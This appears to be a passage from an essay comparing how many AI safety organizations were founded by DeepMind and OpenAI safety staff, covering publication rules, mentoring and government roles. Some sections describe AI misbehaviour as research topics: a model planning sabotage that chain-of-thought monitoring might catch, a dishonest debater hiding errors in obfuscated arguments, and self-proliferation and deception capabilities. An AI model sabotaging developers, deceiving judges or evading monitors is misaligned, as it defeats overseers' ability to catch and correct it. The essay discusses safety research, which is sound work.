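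These were students' intentions in 2010, and intentions can be a poor guide to what people do. *Are Foreign STEM PhDs More Entrepreneurial?* (Roach, Sauermann and Skrentny, 2019) found that foreign doctoral students in the United States were more likely than American students to say they wanted to found or join a start-up, but less likely to found or join one in their first industry job.

Access to data and computing power may also have kept researchers at DeepMind. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) documents a growing flow of researchers from universities to companies such as Google, and suggests that data and infrastructure helped draw deep learning specialists to these companies. Someone who joined DeepMind for its computing power would lose it by starting a small nonprofit. But staff left OpenAI even though it also had far more computing power than a nonprofit could afford.

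Expert colleagues, however, seem to help people become founders. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes research by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin on AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Graduates of those universities then founded fewer AI start-ups, and the effect was strongest for doctoral students. Gofman and Jin attribute this to the students' loss of a source of specialized knowledge. DeepMind's safety staff worked among many experts, so on this evidence they should have been well prepared to found organizations.

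The two laboratories also differed less than the argument requires. OpenAI's website listed 161 research papers going back to 2016, according to a 2023 article in DP Tribune. Jan Leike, Richard Ngo and Irving all worked at both laboratories, and DeepMind researchers outside safety have founded dozens of companies. An interest in publishing might have made DeepMind's safety staff a little less likely to found organizations, but there is no direct evidence that they cared more about papers than OpenAI's safety staff did.

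### The tighter publication rules

DeepMind later made it harder to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind blocked other papers completely, such as those with sensitive information about its Gemini models. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

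If people stayed at DeepMind because they could publish, more of them should have left when publishing became harder. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened as it tightened its publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for research-minded staff.

That is plausible, but the timing can't prove it. Zeki published DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures for only two dates, spring 2023 and summer 2026, so the ratios don't show whether the decline sped up after the new rules. Google had also begun to restrict publishing before those rules. In 2023, DP Tribune relayed a Washington Post report that Google researchers would release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products. In spring 2023, DeepMind was still hiring about 12 people for each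 one who left.

Many other things changed between those dates. Competitors made large offers, morale fell, and Google failed to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 as promised, then missed another date in July, according to Fortune (2026). Over about a year, DeepMind also reassigned most of the original AlphaFold2 paper's authors, some of them to Gemini projects. A biologist reassigned to a chatbot might well leave even if DeepMind published all her papers.

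A better test would compare researchers whose papers the embargo affected with those whose papers it did not, before and after it began. Zeki's breakdown by field allows a rough comparison of the two groups, but not of the periods before and after the embargo. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images or sound) made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science.

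One would expect this if an embargo on generative-AI papers drove people away, but also if competitors were trying hardest to hire people who could build language models. Most of those who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also have commercial secrets to protect, so freedom to publish was probably not the main attraction for all of them.

The rules reported in 2025 also came too late to explain why most of DeepMind's safety founders left. Tom McGrath, Toby Shevlane and Irving had already gone, and Rishub Jain is not known to have left over publishing. The rules could still lead researchers to leave and found organizations in future. Resolution, Irving's nonprofit, plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm. That could appeal to a researcher tired of waiting for approval.

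### Did the rules affect safety papers?

They affected at least some work close to safety. Nicholas Carlini studied the security of machine learning models at Google Brain from 2018 and then at DeepMind after the merger. He resigned in March 2025, a few weeks before the Financial Times report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through. He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

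Carlini thought research on security flaws should be open by default, because no single organization could find and fix them all. DeepMind seems to have treated some of this work as a commercial or diplomatic problem. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back papers showing Google's models performing badly or pointing out weaknesses in OpenAI's.

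But DeepMind's safety team kept publishing. By 7 April 2025 the company had released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper on how to prevent serious harm from AGI. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, praised its frank discussion of the danger of misalignment in *Import AI 407*. The safety team's leaders were still publishing summaries of its research in July 2026.

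The rules probably had little effect on general research about how to make AGI safe and mainly restricted papers that exposed flaws in particular products. This is a guess, because outsiders can't see most of the papers DeepMind blocked. If it is right, researchers who wanted to test companies' models and publish the results had more reason to leave than those who wanted to work on alignment theory.

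Carlini's next step shows why such a departure may not produce a new organization. He could have started a security nonprofit, with several potential funders interested and much of the planning done. After months of thought, he joined Anthropic for a year instead. He expected to have more influence where people were training large models, and he thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. The job was also easier to leave, since he could quit after two months if it went badly but would have wanted to give a nonprofit at least two or three years.

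Anthropic had told Carlini that it treats safety research as something to share and keeps its work on better models and products private. He had spent more than 20 hours talking to people there, and he admitted that he might have received special assurances. He was not a known member of DeepMind's safety team, so his case can't represent theirs. But it is a rare first-hand account of someone at DeepMind considering whether to found an organization, and neither money nor interest in research stopped him.

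### Who had built large language models?

Anthropic's founders had experience building large language models, which almost nobody on DeepMind's safety staff had at the start of 2021. Dario Amodei had co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, then among the world's largest language models. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. The GPT-3 paper lists Tom Brown as first author and Ben Mann, an early Anthropic employee, as second.

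Four of Anthropic's seven founders, Amodei, Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had also co-written the paper on scaling laws. This would have been very useful for raising money, because they could estimate roughly how much better a bigger model would be before training it, while most start-ups can only hope that more spending will improve their product.

Safety and model building overlapped at OpenAI partly because of Amodei. His researchers had first tested learning from human feedback on toy problems, such as teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. He wanted a language model good enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about their values, which was one of his reasons for making the GPT models bigger. People who came to OpenAI to work on safety could therefore end up learning how to train a very large model.

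Most of DeepMind's safety founders had done a different kind of work, as the table shows.

| Founder | Main job before leaving | Led work on large language models? | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (OpenAI) | Vice president of research | Yes | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) | Chief scientist | Yes | Safe Superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano (OpenAI) | Head of a seven-person alignment team | Not mainly; worked on human feedback | ARC |
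| Beth Barnes (OpenAI) | Alignment researcher | Not known | METR |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI) | Governance researcher | No | AI Futures Project |
| Miles Brundage (OpenAI) | Policy researcher and adviser | No | AVERI |
| Geoffrey Irving (DeepMind) | Leader of alignment and language-model teams | Yes | Resolution |
| Tom McGrath (DeepMind) | Founder of an interpretability team | Not known | Goodfire |
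| Toby Shevlane (DeepMind) | Researcher on evaluation and governance | No | Mantic |
| Rishub Jain (DeepMind) | Researcher on AlphaFold, then human oversight of AI | Not known | Sampura |

This comparison of seniority is incomplete because it includes only people who founded something. Rohin Shah, for example, was helping to lead a DeepMind safety team of at least 30 people by 2024, a much larger group than Christiano had managed. But an investor who wanted another OpenAI would have valued experience running the team that trains a company's best model much more than experience running a large safety team.

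Irving had both kinds. He moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo on the benefits of larger language models. DeepMind gave this research more resources after GPT-3 came out in 2020. According to Resolution, Irving then led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. He was therefore about as close to Amodei's position as anyone on DeepMind's safety staff, but he left to work in government rather than start a competitor.

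Irving's example shows that the right experience was not enough. At the time, he had little faith in safety research outside the big AI companies, and there is no sign that he had a group of colleagues who wanted to leave with him. Timing may also have mattered. Anthropic's founders had already built GPT-3 when they left OpenAI, while DeepMind was only beginning to invest heavily in language models.

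People who had led major projects at DeepMind outside its safety teams, such as David Silver, later founded large companies. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google at about the same time in August 2026, in a wave of departures that produced the start-up Discovery Loop. Such departures make it harder to argue that DeepMind's culture stopped senior people from founding companies. They fit better with the idea that investors wanted people who had built famous systems, few of whom worked on safety at DeepMind.

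### Did small nonprofits need the same experience?

Of the ten organizations, only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence set out to build the most powerful AI themselves, and their founders had unusual experience of building models. These two companies account for the whole numerical gap. Without them, each laboratory has four organizations on the broad count, and DeepMind leads by three to two on the narrow count.

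This arithmetic needs some caution because it removes organizations only from OpenAI's side, and Amodei and Sutskever might still have founded smaller organizations without their experience. It also does not remove the difference in timing, since ARC began in 2021 and METR became independent in 2023, before anyone from DeepMind's safety staff had founded an organization.

Neither of those nonprofits needed a team that could train a model like GPT-3. Barnes's time at OpenAI may have helped her get access to GPT-4. But ARC needed only a few good theorists, and DeepMind's Alignment team also had people who worked on conceptual questions. Christiano's advantage with donors came more from his connections and research than from his rank.

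Kokotajlo and Shevlane had very similar jobs in governance, and both founded forecasting organizations without having held senior jobs at their old employers or bringing a team of engineers with them.

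## Did DeepMind's influence travel through papers, students and government instead?

DeepMind's safety researchers have influenced the field through papers, mentoring and government work, but mostly alongside founding organizations rather than instead of it. Several of the people involved later became founders. People from OpenAI influenced the field in the same ways and still founded more organizations.

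A count of organizations misses a lot of influence. If one researcher writes a paper that changes how every company tests its models, and another starts a nonprofit with five staff, only the nonprofit is counted. DeepMind could therefore have shaped the field as much as OpenAI while leaving few new organizations behind. But this would explain the gap only if DeepMind's influence was that large, and if its researchers would have founded organizations had they not been writing papers or mentoring students.

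### Testing models for dangerous abilities

DeepMind's best-known contribution to AI governance is probably *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed that developers test both whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whether it would tend to. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deceiving people, attacking computer systems and helping someone get weapons. Developers, it recommended, should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had bad goals of its own. It also recommended that worrying results be able to delay or stop a model's training as well as its release.

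Five months later, similar ideas appeared in British government guidance. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) included model evaluation among nine practices for AI companies and defined "dangerous capabilities" as a key term. It suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause development if a model reached one without the agreed safeguards.

This looks like the DeepMind paper's influence, although none of the guide's seven footnotes cites it. The government thanked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for their help, and each employed at least one of the paper's authors. The ideas may have reached officials through those people or through someone else, since researchers at several organizations were already discussing such tests.

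ARC's evaluations group had already run such tests on GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, two months before the paper came out, and Shevlane and colleagues cited the group's work. One of the nine capabilities they listed, "self-proliferation", is much the same ability to spread and gather resources that ARC had tested for in GPT-4.

Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at DeepMind. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were at OpenAI, while Jack Clark and Paul Christiano had left OpenAI to found Anthropic and ARC, respectively. DeepMind staff led the work and deserve most of the credit, but current and former OpenAI staff deserve some too. The two laboratories also share credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Resolution calls today's primary alignment technique. Geoffrey Irving worked on it at both.

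A reader who shared the evaluation paper in the forum post *DeepMind* called it "the first great public writeup on model evals for averting existential catastrophe". The praise came from outside the company, but one reader's opinion doesn't show how many developers changed what they did.

DeepMind's safety team built a set of dangerous capability tests and ran them on its own models. In 2024 Shah and colleagues described the set as the broadest published so far. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the tests had informed the design of evaluations at other organizations, which they didn't name. They also reported that DeepMind researchers had contributed test environments to OpenAI's public set of dangerous capability evaluations.

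Other companies also influenced DeepMind. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, follows the same broad approach as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. Under this approach, a company decides in advance which dangerous capabilities would require which safeguards. Shah and colleagues took pride in showing that the approach could work at a large technology company as well as at a small start-up. That was a useful contribution, but DeepMind was adapting an approach that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, already had.

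### Chain of thought, interpretability and debate

The safety team's boldest claim is about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out. Shah and Farquhar recall that a couple of years earlier, the prevailing opinion they heard was that this reasoning was "unfaithful". It often did not reflect how the model had reached its answer, so many people thought it was useless for catching bad behaviour.

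The DeepMind team thought this was wrong for the cases that mattered most. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may have little to do with its answer. On a hard problem, the model needs the written steps to get the answer, so they must contain information about what it is doing. Planning an elaborate sabotage of its developer's work would probably be a hard problem too, so someone reading the chain of thought would have a chance of noticing the plan.

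The team published experiments supporting this argument. It also proposed a measure, opaque serial depth, to estimate how far the argument still applies to a new type of model that might do more of its reasoning out of sight. With researchers from several other organizations, it wrote a position paper on why chains of thought were worth monitoring. According to Shah and Farquhar, their work helped produce a tentative industry consensus that chains of thought are very useful and worth preserving.

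They describe this as their own impression, and nobody outside DeepMind is known to have confirmed it. Alex Turner also values the chain of thought highly, but he came from the same company, so his view is hardly independent evidence. The joint position paper makes credit harder to assign, since researchers elsewhere must have found the argument convincing enough to sign. Better evidence would be a competitor citing DeepMind's work as a reason for keeping its own models' reasoning readable.

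A less famous project has had a clearer effect outside DeepMind. The team worked with Epoch, an independent research organization that tracks AI progress, on a way to combine results from many tests into one approximate measure of a model's overall ability, mainly to detect whether AI progress was speeding up. Epoch now uses the method in its public Epoch Capabilities Index.

The team has given other interpretability researchers tools as well as papers. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for two of Google's open models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hope to work out what each feature represents. Training a set of autoencoders for every layer of a model is a lot of work for a university student, and Gemma Scope let students skip that work.

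The team then tried to use sparse autoencoders for practical tasks and got mainly negative results, so it moved most of its effort to other methods. Shah and Farquhar believe this change significantly influenced interpretability researchers elsewhere. That is plausible, because a team that has invested heavily in a technique is credible when it reports negative results, but again the only evidence is Shah and Farquhar's own opinion.

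DeepMind researchers help set the agenda in mechanistic interpretability, along with many others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out what the field still had to solve. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of DeepMind wrote it with researchers from Anthropic, universities and several new organizations. The corresponding authors, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, were then at Apollo Research. Chughtai later joined DeepMind's safety staff, so people also moved from the new organizations to DeepMind.

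The team's theoretical work on debate connects directly to an organization on DeepMind's list. In theory, a judge with limited time can settle extremely hard questions by having two AI systems debate them, as long as both play perfectly. Real systems will not, and a dishonest debater can exploit this with an "obfuscated argument", which breaks an easy problem into many hard ones and hides a mistake in one of them. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake.

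DeepMind's researchers proposed a version called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the false step in an argument. Instead, it estimates the probability that each step is true, and a debater who objects has to say which probability is unreasonable. A dishonest debater can't do this, because it has hidden the mistake too well to find it. Experiments with debate have been less encouraging than the theory. Debate did significantly worse than giving the judge the information that only the debaters had, and it didn't help a weak judge who already had all the information.

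Resolution also plans to work on debate. Irving did not need DeepMind's latest papers to learn about the method, but the nonprofit and DeepMind's team are now working on closely related problems, and each can use what the other publishes.

The evidence suggests that DeepMind's papers have had substantial influence on the field, but it is hard to say whether they have had as much as OpenAI's. Much of the work had authors from both laboratories, and the strongest claims of influence come from the researchers themselves.

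### Students

DeepMind's safety researchers have also mentored newcomers to AI safety through MATS, a training programme that pairs each participant with an experienced researcher, usually for about three months. In 2024 Shah and colleagues named seven members of their team who had been mentors, including Nanda, Turner and Viktoriya Krakovna. In the two years to July 2026, the team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research, not all of them through MATS.

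Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has been an unusually active mentor. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he reported in 2025 that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. A more recent MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*, puts the number of scholars at about 60. MATS has trained just over 500 people, so he has mentored roughly one in nine of them.

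Most of Nanda's scholars took jobs at existing organizations. In 2025 seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Some went to DeepMind, including Conmy, who now leads a team there under Nanda, and Josh Engels, who later left for METR. Nanda gave these figures in an advertisement for new applicants, so he had good reason to mention his most successful scholars and omit any who left the field.

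Joseph Bloom is the only former scholar of Nanda's known to have founded an AI safety organization. He co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for interpretability research. Bloom says he then took charge of a team at UK AISI that looks inside models for signs of deception. Decode Research does not count toward DeepMind's total because Bloom was a student of someone at DeepMind, not a member of its staff. Including it would raise the broad count from four to five, but the same rule would then have to apply to everyone OpenAI's staff and alumni have taught.

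MATS reports that 10% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active. At that rate, about five of Nanda's first 50 scholars would be co-founders. There could be co-founders besides Bloom whom Nanda didn't mention, so the comparison is not good evidence that his scholars founded less than average. The 10% also counts people rather than organizations, and several of them may have started the same one together.

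The two best-known organizations from MATS owe little to DeepMind's mentors. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, mentored both Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. Hobbhahn thinks Apollo would almost certainly not exist without the programme. Founders need to know and trust one another, and he credits the months MATS gave them to watch each other work before having to commit to anything, rather than its teaching.

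That benefit came from bringing people together in one place, and it would have been much the same whichever company had supplied the mentors. It may also explain why MATS has such an effect on whether its scholars found organizations, even though most of the research advice they get has nothing to do with running one. In a 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often credited the programme with improving their research skills, followed by a stronger CV and professional contacts. MATS's analysts warn that alumni who had done well were more likely to respond.

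Roach and Sauermann's finding about academic advisers suggests that mentors who have never founded anything are less likely to inspire students to start organizations, though they can still be excellent research supervisors. In autumn 2026 MATS added a separate track for founding organizations and building the field, whose mentors include founders and chief executives. DeepMind's safety staff are well placed to teach interpretability, but very few of them could mentor students on this track.

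Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and many nonprofits have also mentored people through MATS. DeepMind may have contributed more than OpenAI, but no comparison is available, and DeepMind's record would look much more ordinary without Nanda.

### Government

As chief scientist of UK AISI, Irving could influence several AI companies at once, whereas a team leader at DeepMind mainly influences one. UK AISI described its early work as learning to assess the safety of models, encouraging more safety research and developing global standards with other governments and companies.

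The Alignment Project, a £30 million fund run by UK AISI's alignment team, was another source of influence. The people who run a fund of that size can start new lines of research by paying for work in many places, without founding anything themselves.

Some of DeepMind's influence on UK AISI was less direct. Nanda's former scholars led two of its research teams in 2025, and DeepMind's safety team worked with UK AISI on the practical problems of monitoring AI agents for sabotage. UK AISI also put a lot of its effort into testing models for dangerous abilities, much as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes its aim of developing the best available tests of capabilities that matter for safety. UK AISI may have taken this idea from DeepMind, ARC or the companies whose models it was testing.

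People from OpenAI went into government too. Leung left OpenAI for UK AISI, where she worked alongside Irving, and Christiano joined the equivalent institute in the United States. Among the best-known examples, at least as many senior people went into government from OpenAI as from DeepMind, though a full list of both institutes' staff might give a different result.

Christiano had influence in government even before he worked there. In October 2023 he was one of eight experts who reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for Britain's upcoming international summit on AI safety. The reviewers gave comments but did not endorse the paper. ARC, the nonprofit he had founded, helped with the guide to company practices published that month. Running a small nonprofit may have helped Christiano gain this influence, because officials could ask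 ARC for advice without worrying that it was protecting a product.

### Did these routes replace founding?

The table shows what six people did, three from each laboratory. They were chosen because their careers are well documented, so the table can't show how often people with this kind of influence become founders.

| Person | Laboratory | Influence by other routes | Organization founded |
|---|---|---|---|
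| Toby Shevlane | DeepMind | Led the 2023 paper on testing models | Mantic, the next year |
| Geoffrey Irving | DeepMind | Chief scientist of UK AISI | Resolution, after leaving UK AISI |
| Neel Nanda | DeepMind | Mentored about 60 researchers | None; still at DeepMind |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Co-wrote the 2023 paper | AI Futures Project, the next year |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Worked for the US government | ARC, before joining the government |
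| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Co-wrote the 2023 paper; worked at UK AISI | None known since OpenAI |

Writing an influential paper evidently did not stop Shevlane from founding a company, Mantic. His paper gave success in forecasting competitions about world affairs as an example of a dangerous capability, because such success would suggest that a model understood politics well enough to gain power. Mantic now enters its AI system in competitions of that kind. Counting Clark and Christiano, four of the paper's 21 authors founded organizations that appear in this comparison, one from DeepMind and three from OpenAI.

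Mentoring is the route most likely to have kept someone at DeepMind. Nanda takes about eight scholars at a time for the main part of the programme. They work in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. That comes to about six hours of meetings a week, a modest commitment alongside a full-time job. Someone who wants to train dozens of interpretability researchers might otherwise have to start an institute, raise money for it and give up access to DeepMind's models. Nanda can train them while staying at DeepMind, though there is no sign that he ever planned to start an institute.

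Publishing papers and mentoring students may have made some researchers more willing to stay at DeepMind, and government jobs may have given some of those who left an alternative to founding an organization. But the dates don't fit a large effect on the total. DeepMind's safety staff founded no organizations in the years before MATS began in late 2021, and four after UK AISI began in 2023. If these routes had drawn away many would-be founders, the number of new organizations should have fallen. Funding grew over the same period, so it could have encouraged some founders while these routes held back others, but the routes can't explain why staff founded no organizations in the early years.

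DeepMind's safety researchers could influence the field through papers from the start, since they were publishing by 2016. But OpenAI's researchers were publishing then too, including the people who later founded Anthropic and ARC.

Irving's more than two years at UK AISI probably didn't delay him in founding a nonprofit. Given his faith in company research at the time, he would more likely have stayed in industry without the government job. Through UK AISI, he found some of the people he later founded the nonprofit Resolution with. UK AISI's alignment team had already worked with Timaeus, and Resolution names that experience as one of the main reasons the two groups joined together. Hoogland, who co-founded Resolution with Irving, had become a safety researcher through MATS.
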